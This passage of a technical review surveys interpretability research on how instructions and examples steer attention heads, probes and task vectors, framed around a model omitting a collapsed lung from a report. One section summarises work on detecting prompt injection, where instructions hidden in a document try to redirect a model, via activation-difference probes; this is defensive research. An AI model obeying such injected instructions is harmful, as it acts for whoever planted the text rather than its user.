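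In other failures, the prompt activated a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, and then gave the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was Dodge, the car's maker. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for "maker" and strengthened those for "country".

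Shin's results might have the same explanation. Perhaps "work up the nodule" leaves a competing task, such as "warn about emergencies", strongly active in Claude Opus 4.8 but only weakly active in GPT-4o. This is a guess, and the method may not be able to test it. The method counts a head as lexical for a prompt if one of the head's top ten decoded words is on a list of words for the task, so it works best for tasks that have a simple name. The threshold is also lenient, because a head has to pass this test for only 10% of the prompts in a given style.

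### Recognising a task and learning it

Suppose the examples in a prompt are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". To label a new review, the model has to recognise that the answer should be one of those two words and learn which kind of review gets which word. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that largely different attention heads are responsible for recognising the possible answers and for learning which one applies.

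They scored the heads by geometry. Every word in the vocabulary has a direction in the unembedding matrix, and the directions for the possible labels together span a small subspace. If a is a head's output at the final position, then

recognition score = length of the part of a inside the label subspace

learning score = (average over wrong labels of a · (u_right − u_wrong)) / recognition score

where u is the unembedding direction of a label. A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the labels in general. A head with a high learning score pushes it towards the right label and away from the others.

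Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The first result is partly expected, because the recognition heads were chosen for pushing the output towards the labels. Changing the examples gave stronger evidence. When Yang, Cho and Inoue scrambled the letters of the reviews, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made hardly any difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing the original recognition heads did little harm.

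Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend mostly to the new item. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, the recognition heads restored most of the lost classification accuracy. The learning heads helped more with writing a positive or negative review, which has no fixed set of answers. A nodule work-up is closer to the writing task, so a vector that mainly narrows the choice of labels would probably capture only part of it.

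### Writers and cancellers

Some heads that respond to the task work against the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three small Pythia models on puzzles in which pairs of digits are labelled A or B by a hidden rule. In one puzzle, the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7. The model sees four labelled pairs and then labels a fifth.

Wang identified attention heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples, then changed the rule while keeping the final pair the same. This showed whether each head moved the model towards the answer the rule required or away from it. Wang calls the helpful heads writers and the harmful ones cancellers. Writers put 34–52% of their attention on the example labels, while cancellers put 9–17 percentage points less there and more on the commas and spaces. Even so, most of the cancellers' influence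 on the answer came from the digits and labels, so attention weights alone would again have been misleading.

Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and puzzle type. In the smallest model, accuracy on one type of puzzle rose from 54.6% to 61.4%. Replacing the outputs with their averages had a less consistent effect, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. The models were bad at the puzzles before these changes, with none scoring above 61%, and a model that does a task well may have less cancellation of this kind.

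Wang's most useful result for other studies is that the two groups can hide each other's effects. In the smallest model, removing the writers lowered support for the right answer by 0.25 nats (a unit of log-probability), and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so anyone who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads did not matter.

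One group of cancelling heads opposed the right answer on the puzzles but supported it when the task was to give antonyms. Wang selected the heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so some may not belong to function vectors in the original sense.

### Detecting a change of task

A model's representation of its task should change when the task does. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this in *Get my drift?* to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a document the model will read. For instance, a user might ask a question about a web page that contains an instruction to do something else.

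They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt twice, first with only the user's request and then with the document added. A linear probe received the difference:

change = activations(request + document) − activations(request)

The probe separated clean documents from those with an injected instruction in six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The best layers scored at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.70 at the first layer tested to 0.98 at layer 7 and 0.999 at layer 23.

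The probe might have been detecting a sudden change of topic, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also put the same questions into both kinds of document. In the clean documents, a question was part of the prose ("you may be wondering..."), while in the others it was a request to the model. The probe now scored 0.58 at layer 7 of a small model, which is close to chance, but 0.99 at layer 15. By the middle layers, the activations distinguished a question addressed to the model from the same question mentioned in the text.

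In the usual set-up, the prompt ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, which made an injected instruction easier for the probe to detect. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the probe may work without this request. They also found that the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so an instruction can be clearly detectable in the activations without affecting the answer. The probe detects that a new instruction has arrived, which is easier than determining which task the model will perform.

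### What the task makes the model use

Most of these experiments can't show how a task makes a model leave something out, because their inputs contain nothing to leave out. The input is often a single word, such as "Japan" or "push". Finding a vector that makes the model name Japan's capital doesn't show how the model would handle a second country in the same prompt.

The tasks with lists come closer. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first. They then combined them:

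capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

With the combined vector, GPT-J gave the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with ten examples. The cases where the arithmetic works suggest that choosing an item and doing something with it are partly separate, and Todd and colleagues propose that different mechanisms may be responsible for each.

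"Work up the nodule" also specifies both an item and what to do with it. Some heads fetch items from the input, and the instruction could stop them from fetching the sentence about the collapsed lung. It could also leave that fetching unchanged but make words about nodules more likely in the answer, much as recognition heads make valid labels more likely. A probe could find the same task representation in both cases, so telling them apart requires tracking what the heads fetch.

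## How do attention heads pick out what the task needs?

"Find the fruit" is a much simpler instruction than "work up the nodule", but both require the model to pick out the one relevant thing from several in the input. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses simple instructions like the first to study how attention heads fetch the right item. In a typical prompt, the model gets a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", then a request to find the fruit, and then "Answer:". It should continue with "Peach".

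### Matching a condition against a list

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Certain heads in its middle layers attend from the last token of the prompt to whichever item fits the request, and Sen Sharma and colleagues call these filter heads. The researchers tested the queries and keys of these heads separately. To test the query, they did the following:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the fruit, and save the head's query at the last token.
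2. Run it on a different list with a request for the vehicle. This list also contains a fruit, which is now a wrong answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the head's query with the saved one.

In the third run, the head attends to the fruit instead of the vehicle. The two lists have no items in common, so the saved query must encode a general property, such as "is a fruit".

Moving the query of one head usually isn't enough to change the answer, since the other filter heads still have their old queries and can compensate. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask over all the heads to find a small set that worked together, and it selected 79, less than 2% of the total. When they moved the queries of all 79, the fruit became the most probable item on the list in 86% of cases. Moving the queries of 79 random heads never had this effect.

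Moving the queries still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit. This suggests that the head doesn't attend to an apple just because the query encodes the old answer, say a plum, and apples resemble plums. Queries can also be combined. Adding the query for fruit to the one for vehicles made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

To test the keys, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the query as before and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then picked the unrelated item 78% of the time. So the query encodes the condition, each key encodes what its item is, and the head attends to items whose keys match the query.

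The table shows how often moving the queries made the model pick the item that fit the moved condition. The researchers used only types of object to locate the heads. For nationalities and landmarks, the prompt began with a reminder to recall the relevant facts.

| Condition | Llama 70B | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% | 82% | 86% | 83% |
| Person's profession | 84% | 77% | 83% | 76% |
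| Person's nationality | 63% | 40% | 39% | 53% |
| Landmark's country | 67% | 46% | 49% | 49% |

For words that rhyme, the figure was only 4% in Llama 70B. A filter head can only match a condition against what earlier layers have put into an item's activations, and a word's meaning is probably easier to find there than its sound. Consistent with this, telling Llama 70B to recall people's nationalities before it read their names raised the score from 50% to 63%. Similarly, a filter for emergencies could find the collapsed lung only if the model had already inferred, at the tokens of "pneumothorax", that the patient is in danger.

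The model needs these heads to pick out items. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the 79 filter heads from attending to anything except the prompt's first token, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. But removing the filter heads had almost no effect on questions such as "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?", where accuracy was still 98.6%. The model evidently has another way to check whether something is present, so it may not use the same heads when asked directly about a collapsed lung as when asked to pick something out.

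The heads that select the item are mostly different from the heads that represent the task. Only seven of the 79 filter heads were also among the top 79 heads that carry function vectors, which are task representations that can be moved between prompts. Ablating the function-vector heads lowered accuracy to 88%, so they matter somewhat, perhaps because they specify the form of the answer.

### Marking items while reading

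In all of these experiments, the question came after the list. When the question came first, Llama 70B was just as accurate (99.3%), but moving the queries from one such prompt to another had almost no effect.

When the question comes first, the causal mask lets each item's tokens attend to the question, so the model can check each item as it reads and mark the ones that fit. At the end it only has to find the mark. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two methods to eager and lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result either as soon as it can or only when the result is needed.

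Researchers tested for the marks by replacing the activations at each item's tokens with activations for the same word in a neutral text. This keeps the word's ordinary meaning but removes anything that depends on the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last.

They then planted a mark on one item by taking its activations from a run in which it was the right answer, and taking every other item's activations from runs in which that item was wrong. They also patched in the activations of the last two tokens from a run with another question. As long as this last patch was in an early layer, the model chose the marked item, even though it fit neither question. When the question came last in the prompt, planting a mark made almost no difference.

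The model can use both methods at once. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries from a prompt with the question first to one with the question last, those queries still controlled the model's choice 40% of the time. So the filter heads encode the condition to some extent even when the model relies mainly on marks. The model would therefore probably rely mostly on marking if a doctor put "work up the nodule" in the system prompt, and mostly on filtering if the doctor typed it under the findings. The doctor couldn't tell from the model's accuracy which method it was using.

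### Selecting part of a picture

A similar division between queries and keys appears when the input is an image. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the model Qwen3-VL 8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

Here the matching happens before the last token, at the word "star". Gandikota and colleagues replaced the queries of eight heads at this position with queries from a run where the target was a heart. The model then gave the letter inside the heart in its own picture 81% of the time. When they instead gave eight heads the keys from another picture, the model used the star's location in that other picture 83% of the time. Other heads carry the resulting location to the last token, where a set called gaze heads reads the letter from the panel.

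These heads also determine what a model describes in more natural pictures. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, restricted the attention of 100 gaze heads to a chosen panel of a comic strip, and the model described that panel 83.1% of the time. Redirecting the same number of random heads did not steer the description, and redirecting all the heads destroyed the model's text. When they changed the target mid-answer, the model finished describing the current panel and moved to the new one within a few tokens.

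If the picture contains several stars, the model has to list their letters. Gandikota and colleagues found that it recomputes its place in the list at every step. At the comma after each letter, it locates the panel it just read and usually takes the next match to the right. Another set of heads determines whether the list continues. Patching their outputs made a finished list continue in 100% of cases and an unfinished one stop in 97%. So a model can omit an item because it has stopped listing, even though it would have selected that item next.

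### The same facts under two instructions

Lists and panels show how a head finds an item. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, asked how the same heads change when the instruction differs but the input stays the same. Shin did something similar with the scans.

Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts describe a small graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each prompt states whether each of three arrows is present: A → B, B → C and A → C. The instruction determines which of these facts the model has to use. The instruction they call "compose path" asks whether A → B and B → C are both present, while "read direct edge" asks whether A → C is present. If A → B and B → C are present but A → C is absent, the right answer to the first is true, because A leads to C through B, and the right answer to the second is false.

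Mohapatra and Bassett followed three attention heads, H1 to H3 from early to late, and one site in the residual stream of a later layer. At each site they found a task direction, based on the average difference in activations between the two instructions. They then measured two things at the last token of the prompt:

influence of i on j = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

importance of i = m − m(i replaced)

To measure influence, they pushed the output of head i up and then down along its task direction by δ = 2 standard deviations. The resulting positions of site j along its own task direction, also in standard deviations, are zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻. Influence is how far j moves for each unit i moves, including effects that pass through other parts of the model. For importance, m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and m(i replaced) is the same margin after replacing the activation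 at i with its average over other prompts.

In Falcon-H1 1.5B, the smallest of the five models, the influence of head H1 on H3 rose from 0.011 under the path question to 0.024 under the direct question. Its influence on H2 changed from −0.015 to 0.001, and its influence on the residual site fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are all small. Even for the largest, moving H1 by one standard deviation moves the later site by less than 0.05 standard deviations. But H1 clearly affects later sites differently under the two instructions.

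Mohapatra and Bassett also report that influence changes more than importance does, but their evidence is much weaker than it looks. They treated the six influence values as one vector and the four importance values as another, and measured the angle each turned when the instruction changed. The influence vector turned further in all four models they compared. However, the residual site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, so that vector can hardly turn whatever the heads do. With that site left out, influence turned further in two models and importance in the other two, and no difference was statistically clear.

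Mohapatra and Bassett got a stronger result by changing a fact inside the model while leaving the written prompt alone. They took the difference between the activations for "present" and "absent" and added it at the tokens of one arrow. In Gemma 2 9B, this moved the answer by 13 to 17 logits more when the instruction made that arrow relevant than when it didn't, and in Qwen3 14B by 36 to 52 logits more.

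They then restored the later activations at the tokens after the question to their values before the change. This removed roughly half of the difference in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen. So the relevant fact affects the answer largely through those tokens, especially in Qwen.

### Switching the task without changing the instruction

Mohapatra and Bassett next numbered the facts and used two simpler instructions, one to read fact 1 and the other to read fact 2. They averaged the difference in activations between these instructions, much as one extracts a task vector. They added this average before layer 12, at the instruction's number and every token after it, but not at the facts. They computed it from graphs where facts 1 and 2 were both present or both absent, so it represents which fact to read rather than a particular answer.

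After the edit, the models answered from one fact even though the written instruction still specified the other. On 512 prompts where the two facts required opposite answers, both Gemma and Qwen switched answers every time. On another 512 where the two facts required the same answer, both stayed correct every time. Random edits of the same size never changed the answer.

The edit also changed which facts the heads responded to. Mohapatra and Bassett flipped one fact between present and absent and measured the squared change in each head's output at the last token. With the instruction to read fact 1, flipping fact 1 produced a squared change of 16.4 in Gemma's H3, and flipping fact 2 produced a change of 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 for fact 1 and 16.7 for fact 2. In Qwen, H3's response to fact 1 fell from 63.4 to 2.1, and its response to fact 2 rose from 1.6 to 66.3. Mohapatra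 and Bassett also scored all heads in the later layers from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift towards the other fact. The median was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, so the heads described here were typical.

The edit also reproduced much of the pattern of influence among the sites that the other instruction normally produces. The squared distance between the edited pattern and that normal pattern shrank by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

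Restoring either H2 or H3 alone to its pre-edit output recovered at most 1.6% of the change in the answer. Both heads clearly reflect the task switch, but neither controls the answer by itself. Many heads shifted to the other fact at the same time, so the rest may outweigh the restored one.

### Predicting one head from another

If the task changes how H2 affects H3, then knowing the task should help predict H3. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 along two directions that represent the facts, and recorded the change a in H2 and the change b in H3. From these they built a linear map:

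M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ / |a₁|² + b₂a₂ᵀ / |a₂|²)

Multiplying M by a new change in H2 gives a predicted change in H3. The experiment used two versions of M, one built with the task edit and one without it. The test was to predict the effect on H3 of replacing H2's output with its output from a prompt where one fact was different. In Gemma, the version for the current task had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two versions, and in Qwen it had 5.0% less.

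| Prediction of the change in H3 | Error in Gemma | Error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| Map for the current task | 0.007 | 0.100 |

The 5.0% improvement in Qwen is probably not a statistical accident, since its confidence interval runs from 4.0% to 5.9%. But it is weak evidence of how H2 affects H3, because it is small and even the best map misses most of the effect. Predicting that H3 won't change gives an error of 0.124, and the best map only reduces this to 0.100. About 81% of the error is left, compared with 18% in Gemma. One possible reason is that the map ignores any part of H2's change that lies outside the two directions tested.

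Even the Gemma result is narrow. Mohapatra and Bassett built the maps from the same prompt whose response they predicted, so the result doesn't show that a map would work on a new prompt. The gain also came mainly from facts 1 and 2, the ones the instructions asked about.

### Removing what the task does not need

The heads described so far control what information reaches the answer position. A task could also change what happens to information already there. Two studies of in-context learning suggest that models reduce information the task doesn't need.

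Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, compared prompts with eight labelled examples to prompts with none, mostly in Llama 2 70B. The tasks were classifications, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Accuracy was about 80 percentage points higher with the examples. Yet a linear classifier trained on the activations at the last token could separate the classes almost as well without the examples as with them. So even without examples, the activations at that token contained the information needed to classify the text, but the model usually didn't give the right label.

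The examples brought the direction that separates positive from negative reviews closer to the difference between the unembedding vectors for "positive" and "negative". The model gives the right label only if the two line up. In early layers the representations of positive and negative reviews move apart, and from the middle layers on the direction that separates them turns towards the difference between the label vectors.

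To see what each layer kept, Yang and colleagues found the main directions in which the activations for different reviews varied, and projected those from one layer onto the main directions of the next. The next layer has kept a direction if most of its length remains after this projection, and has filtered it out if little remains. After the middle layers, most layers kept directions that decoded to words about the labels and filtered out unrelated ones. The last few layers partly reversed this by bringing unrelated directions back.

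Much of the alignment depended on induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next, in this case labels from the examples. Zeroing the outputs of the top 10% of these heads cut accuracy from 81% to 2.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 79%. Zeroing the induction heads barely changed the separation between the classes, so again the information was present but the answer was wrong.

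Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that examples in a prompt work mainly by removing information about the wrong tasks. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the intended answer was "Male". They argue that the activation at the last token contains information for many possible tasks, and that examples remove what the intended task doesn't need.

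They first showed that removing information can help. They inserted a filter at the last token of a prompt without examples:

h′ = h · W_enc · W_dec

Here h is the activation, W_enc compresses it to a few dimensions, and W_dec expands it again. They trained only the filter and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, a filter that kept at most two of them considerably improved the classification of film reviews, even though later layers at that position could no longer access the rest of the prompt. The filter does more than remove information, since training also teaches W_dec to turn what remains into the right label.

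Next they looked at ordinary prompts with examples, without the filter in place. They measured what share of the variation between inputs lay in the part that the filter would have kept:

task share = total variance of h′ / total variance of h

The task share in the middle and later layers rose with the number of examples, as did accuracy. Cho and colleagues call the heads that increased this share denoising heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, setting their outputs to zero lowered average accuracy from 71% to 55%, while doing the same to random heads lowered it to 67%. The relative drop was larger when the right label didn't appear in any of the examples, so that induction heads could not copy it. Accuracy fell from 15% to 1%, compared with 11% for random heads. In the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 3B, the effect on ordinary prompts was too small to distinguish from chance.

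"Removal" may be too strong a word here. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along the task's direction and 1 along an irrelevant direction. If a head raises the task variance to 9, the task's share of the total rises from 50% to 90%, but the irrelevant variance is unchanged, and a probe could still read that information. Cho and colleagues' account of the heads is compatible with this. They examined a denoising head that attended to words that express sentiment, and they describe it as amplifying the relevant information and so reducing the rest in relative terms.

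The task share does not always rise. A written instruction to predict the sentiment raised accuracy but left the variation in the activations almost the same as with no instruction, even when the instruction named the possible labels. Cho and colleagues conclude that instructions work by a different mechanism from examples. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the instructions worked much less well than the examples, so a larger model that follows instructions reliably might behave differently. But a doctor who asks for a nodule work-up gives an instruction and no examples, and these two studies offer no evidence of removal in that case.

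### What this implies for the collapsed lung

If the omission happens because attention heads pick out the nodule and pass over the lung, the omitted finding should still be intact at its own tokens. The causal mask guarantees this when the instruction comes after the findings. The experiments also show that a model can still use what it has passed over. Moving a query made Llama 70B pick an item that its own question excluded, and the task edit made Gemma and Qwen answer from a fact that nobody had asked for. Neither intervention supplied the answer, so the models must have taken it from the prompt.

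If the instruction comes first, the mask doesn't stop it from affecting how the model represents each item, and marking could in principle replace some of what the model would otherwise have stored about an item. A result from Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests that it doesn't replace everything. In Gemma 27B, they moved queries from prompts with the question last into prompts with the question first. The model picked the item that fit the moved query 41% of the time, even though its marks presumably favoured another item. In those cases, at least, the category of an unmarked item was still available at its tokens. In the other 59%, the category may have been harder to read, or the marks may only have outweighed the query.

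It is much less certain that anyone could recover the finding at the answer position. H3 in Gemma responded about 80 times less to the unrequested fact than to the requested one, and H3 in Qwen about 40 times less. The simpler explanation is that little of the unrequested fact arrived there, rather than that it arrived and was removed. These measurements also cover only single heads, while the residual stream at that position collects the outputs of all of them. A probe can still detect a small response if it is consistent.

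Gandikota and colleagues trained probes at an answer position, the comma in a list of letters. There, a probe could tell which panels matched the request with 99.3% accuracy per panel, including panels the model had not yet named. So choosing one item doesn't erase information about the others still to be named. But those panels all fit the request, unlike the collapsed lung when the request is about a nodule.

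A fairly simple experiment could test whether the model removes irrelevant information. One could train a probe to read something irrelevant to sentiment, such as the film's genre, from the last token of a film review, and see whether adding sentiment examples makes the probe fail. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues report such a test. Without it, we can't tell from a falling share of variance whether the irrelevant information is gone or only weaker relative to the rest.

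Selection and removal also predict different patterns across layers. If no head copies information about the collapsed lung to the answer position, a probe there should fail at every layer, and there is no signal to amplify. If heads copy the finding and later layers remove it, the probe should detect it in the middle layers and then become less accurate. Intervening before that decline might bring the finding back into the report.

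## Do instructions change how the input is read, or only how the answer is produced?

When the doctor's instruction comes before the findings, the model reads "pneumothorax" with the request for a nodule work-up already in its context. It could encode the word differently as a result, or it could encode the word as usual and apply the instruction only when it starts to answer. Psychologists similarly distinguish between processing language (taking in what someone says) and producing it, and in people, instructions seem to affect both. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) asked whether instructions also affect both in language models. They define processing as what happens at the tokens of the text the model has to judge, and production as what happens at the tokens of its answer.

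The boundary is only approximate. As Waldis and colleagues acknowledge, the upper layers at the text's tokens already contain some preparation for the answer.

### The same judgment under three prompts

The experiments used five tasks with yes-or-no answers. The model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it contained a stereotype, whether its reasoning made sense, whether it fitted common knowledge, or whether the last sentence of a short story followed from the events before it. Each task had 5,000 texts. The main models were versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

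Waldis and colleagues put each text in three kinds of prompt: one with the instruction before the text, one with the text before the instruction, and one with four labelled examples instead of an instruction. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the text's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the right answer from the average. They did the same for the answer's tokens.

When the text comes first, the causal mask keeps the instruction from affecting the text's tokens. So if putting the instruction first changes how well a model registers bad grammar, the probe's accuracy at those tokens should differ between the two orders.

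The kind of prompt made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy at the text's tokens, which varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction, compared with 2.2 at the answer's tokens. The models' own accuracy was about 66% with the instruction first and 63% with the text first. Individual answers were much less stable than these averages. The two orders led to the same answer for 77% of texts, and all three prompts did so for only 48%.

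Waldis and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' behaviour, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Across models, tasks and prompts, the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.15 with probe accuracy at the text's tokens and 0.62 with probe accuracy at the answer's tokens. Good encoding of the text may still help, because the correlation at the text's tokens was positive in all five tasks, from 0.15 to 0.37, when they compared individual texts within each task. At the answer's tokens, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

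Some of the 0.62 may be an artifact of where the activations were taken. If they come from the position of the generated word, the probe can detect whether that word is "yes" or "no", and will then be right whenever the model is right. This explanation is plausible because the probe's predictions matched the model's answers best in the earliest layers, where an activation still mostly reflects which token it belongs to. Probe results can also fail to track the model's behaviour. When the instruction reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", the model's accuracy fell by as much as 20.9 points, but the probe results hardly changed at either place.

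### Blocking the instruction

To test for cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues put the instruction before the text and blocked attention to it in two ways. In one version, the text's tokens could not attend to the instruction, but the answer's tokens still could. In the other, no token after the instruction could attend to it.

| | Only the text blocked | Everything later blocked |
|---|---|---|
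| Model's accuracy | −4.0 points | −58.0 points |
| Probe at the text's tokens | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probe at the answer's tokens | varied by task | −3.0 |

The two figures of 0.8 amount to one result, because both versions do the same thing to the text's tokens. The drop of 58 points is also less informative than it looks. It takes the models from about 66% to about 8%, while random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 50%, so they must mostly have stopped giving yes-or-no answers. That isn't surprising, since the instruction is what asked for them. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound. The drop of only 4 points is better evidence for their view, since a model that needed the instruction while reading should do much worse without it.

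However, the results differed widely between the tasks in that average. When the text's tokens could not attend to the instruction, accuracy on grammar fell by 13 points, although the probe at those tokens lost at most 2. The instruction must therefore have changed something at those tokens that helped the model answer and that the probe barely detected. It may have been something like the marks that Llama 70B puts on list items when the question comes first. On the story task, blocking attention to the instruction in the same way raised accuracy by 6 points, so processing the text with the instruction available can also lower accuracy.

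Other kinds of context affect how a model encodes a text far more than instructions do. Ok and Lee's models lost roughly 15 points when the answer options came before the passage, and repeating the options after it recovered 8.2 of them. Waldis's models lost only about 3 points when the instruction came after the text instead of before it. This is likely because a model can't compare an option with the evidence until the evidence has appeared, whereas whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't depend on the question. The collapsed lung is probably closer to the grammar case, because it is an emergency whatever the doctor asks.

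### Asking about something else

The main limitation for our purposes is that these probes test for the property named in the instruction, whereas the collapsed lung is outside the task.

One of Waldis and colleagues' checks comes closer. They replaced the instruction with an unrelated question, whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times, and kept probing for the original property, such as grammaticality, which was now irrelevant to the task. The probe's score fell 2 points at the text's tokens and 10 at the answer's tokens. So the models still encoded whether a sentence was grammatical while answering a question about its letters, but less of that information was available where they produced the answer.

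This is the study's most relevant result for the collapsed lung, and it counts against the idea that a narrow instruction stops a model from encoding the finding. But it may not fully apply, because a language model has to track grammar constantly to predict the next word. It may therefore be more likely to keep encoding grammar than a medical finding when the question is about something else. Grammar is also a property of the whole sentence, while a collapsed lung is one of several items that the answer could include or leave out.

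Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a similar pattern for spelling in 16 open models. They trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter at the word's tokens and at the position where the model answers. At first, a question seemed to change how the models encoded the word. At the word's tokens, the probes could read the last letter more easily in the prompt 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' than in a neutral sentence, by 6.2 points on average and in all 16 models.

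But the two prompts also put different words in front of "cat". Acharya and colleagues tried 'In the word "cat", the last letter is', where the question comes too late to affect how the model reads the word. This raised accuracy by 4.1 points over the neutral sentence. Putting the question first added only another 2.1 points, and did so in just 11 of the models. Most of the apparent effect of the question therefore came from a trivial change of wording. Any comparison of prompt orders can have this problem, because moving the instruction also changes the words before the text. This matters less for Waldis and colleagues, who found almost no difference.

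Word length was an exception. Putting the question first raised accuracy at the word's tokens by 8.9 points, in all 16 models, while the change of wording accounted for 6.3. The models barely encode a word's length at its own tokens unless asked, so a question may help most with properties that a model would not otherwise compute while reading. Acharya and colleagues had not planned to test this with length, so it is weaker evidence than the result for last letters.

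The question made a much bigger difference at the answer position. About 70% of the improvement in how well a probe could read the last letter there came specifically from asking for the last letter. Asking a different question about the word, such as how many letters it has, accounted for 8%, and the rest came from ending the prompt as if an answer should follow. So the answer position mostly contained what the question asked for, while the word's own tokens contained the last letter whether or not the question asked for it.

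### Scale and training

Larger models encode more of the relevant information, and the gain is greater at the answer's tokens than at the text's tokens. Waldis and colleagues found a rise of 46% at the answer's tokens and 30% at the text's tokens from the smallest to the largest Qwen 2.5 model. For OLMo-2, the figures were 30% and 20%.

The letter probes showed the difference more sharply. As model size increased, letters became easier to read at the answer position, but not reliably so at the word's own tokens. The improvement came only from the later layers. In Qwen3 0.6B, the last letter was easier to read at the word than at the answer position, while the reverse was true in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

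Training a model to follow instructions has a similar effect. Waldis and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the trained versions held almost the same information at the text's tokens but considerably more at the answer's tokens. This suggests that the training mostly changes how a model uses what it has encoded. If so, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 might encode a collapsed lung about equally well and differ mainly in whether they report it. Outside researchers can't check this because they don't have access to either model's activations.

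### Comparing activations layer by layer

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a system prompt changes a layer's activations as a whole, whereas a probe tests for one property at a time. They ran the same 100 queries through 17 models (1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters), with and without each of 20 system prompts. The table shows an example of each of the five kinds of prompt and the average share of layers that kind changed in the 14 smaller models.

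| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

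To decide whether a layer had changed, they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare neural networks. Let X hold a layer's activations without the system prompt, with one row for each token and one column for each dimension, and let Y hold the activations at the same tokens with the system prompt. After subtracting each column's average from that column,

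CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each run, make a table of the dot products between every pair of tokens, which shows how similar the tokens are to each other. CKA measures how well the two tables match. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

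Usama and Chang calculated this for each query, averaged it over the 100 queries, and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. The rows of X and Y have to match, so they must be tokens that appear in both runs, mainly those of the query. The method therefore measures how the system prompt affects the model's reading of the query, not what happens while the model writes its answer.

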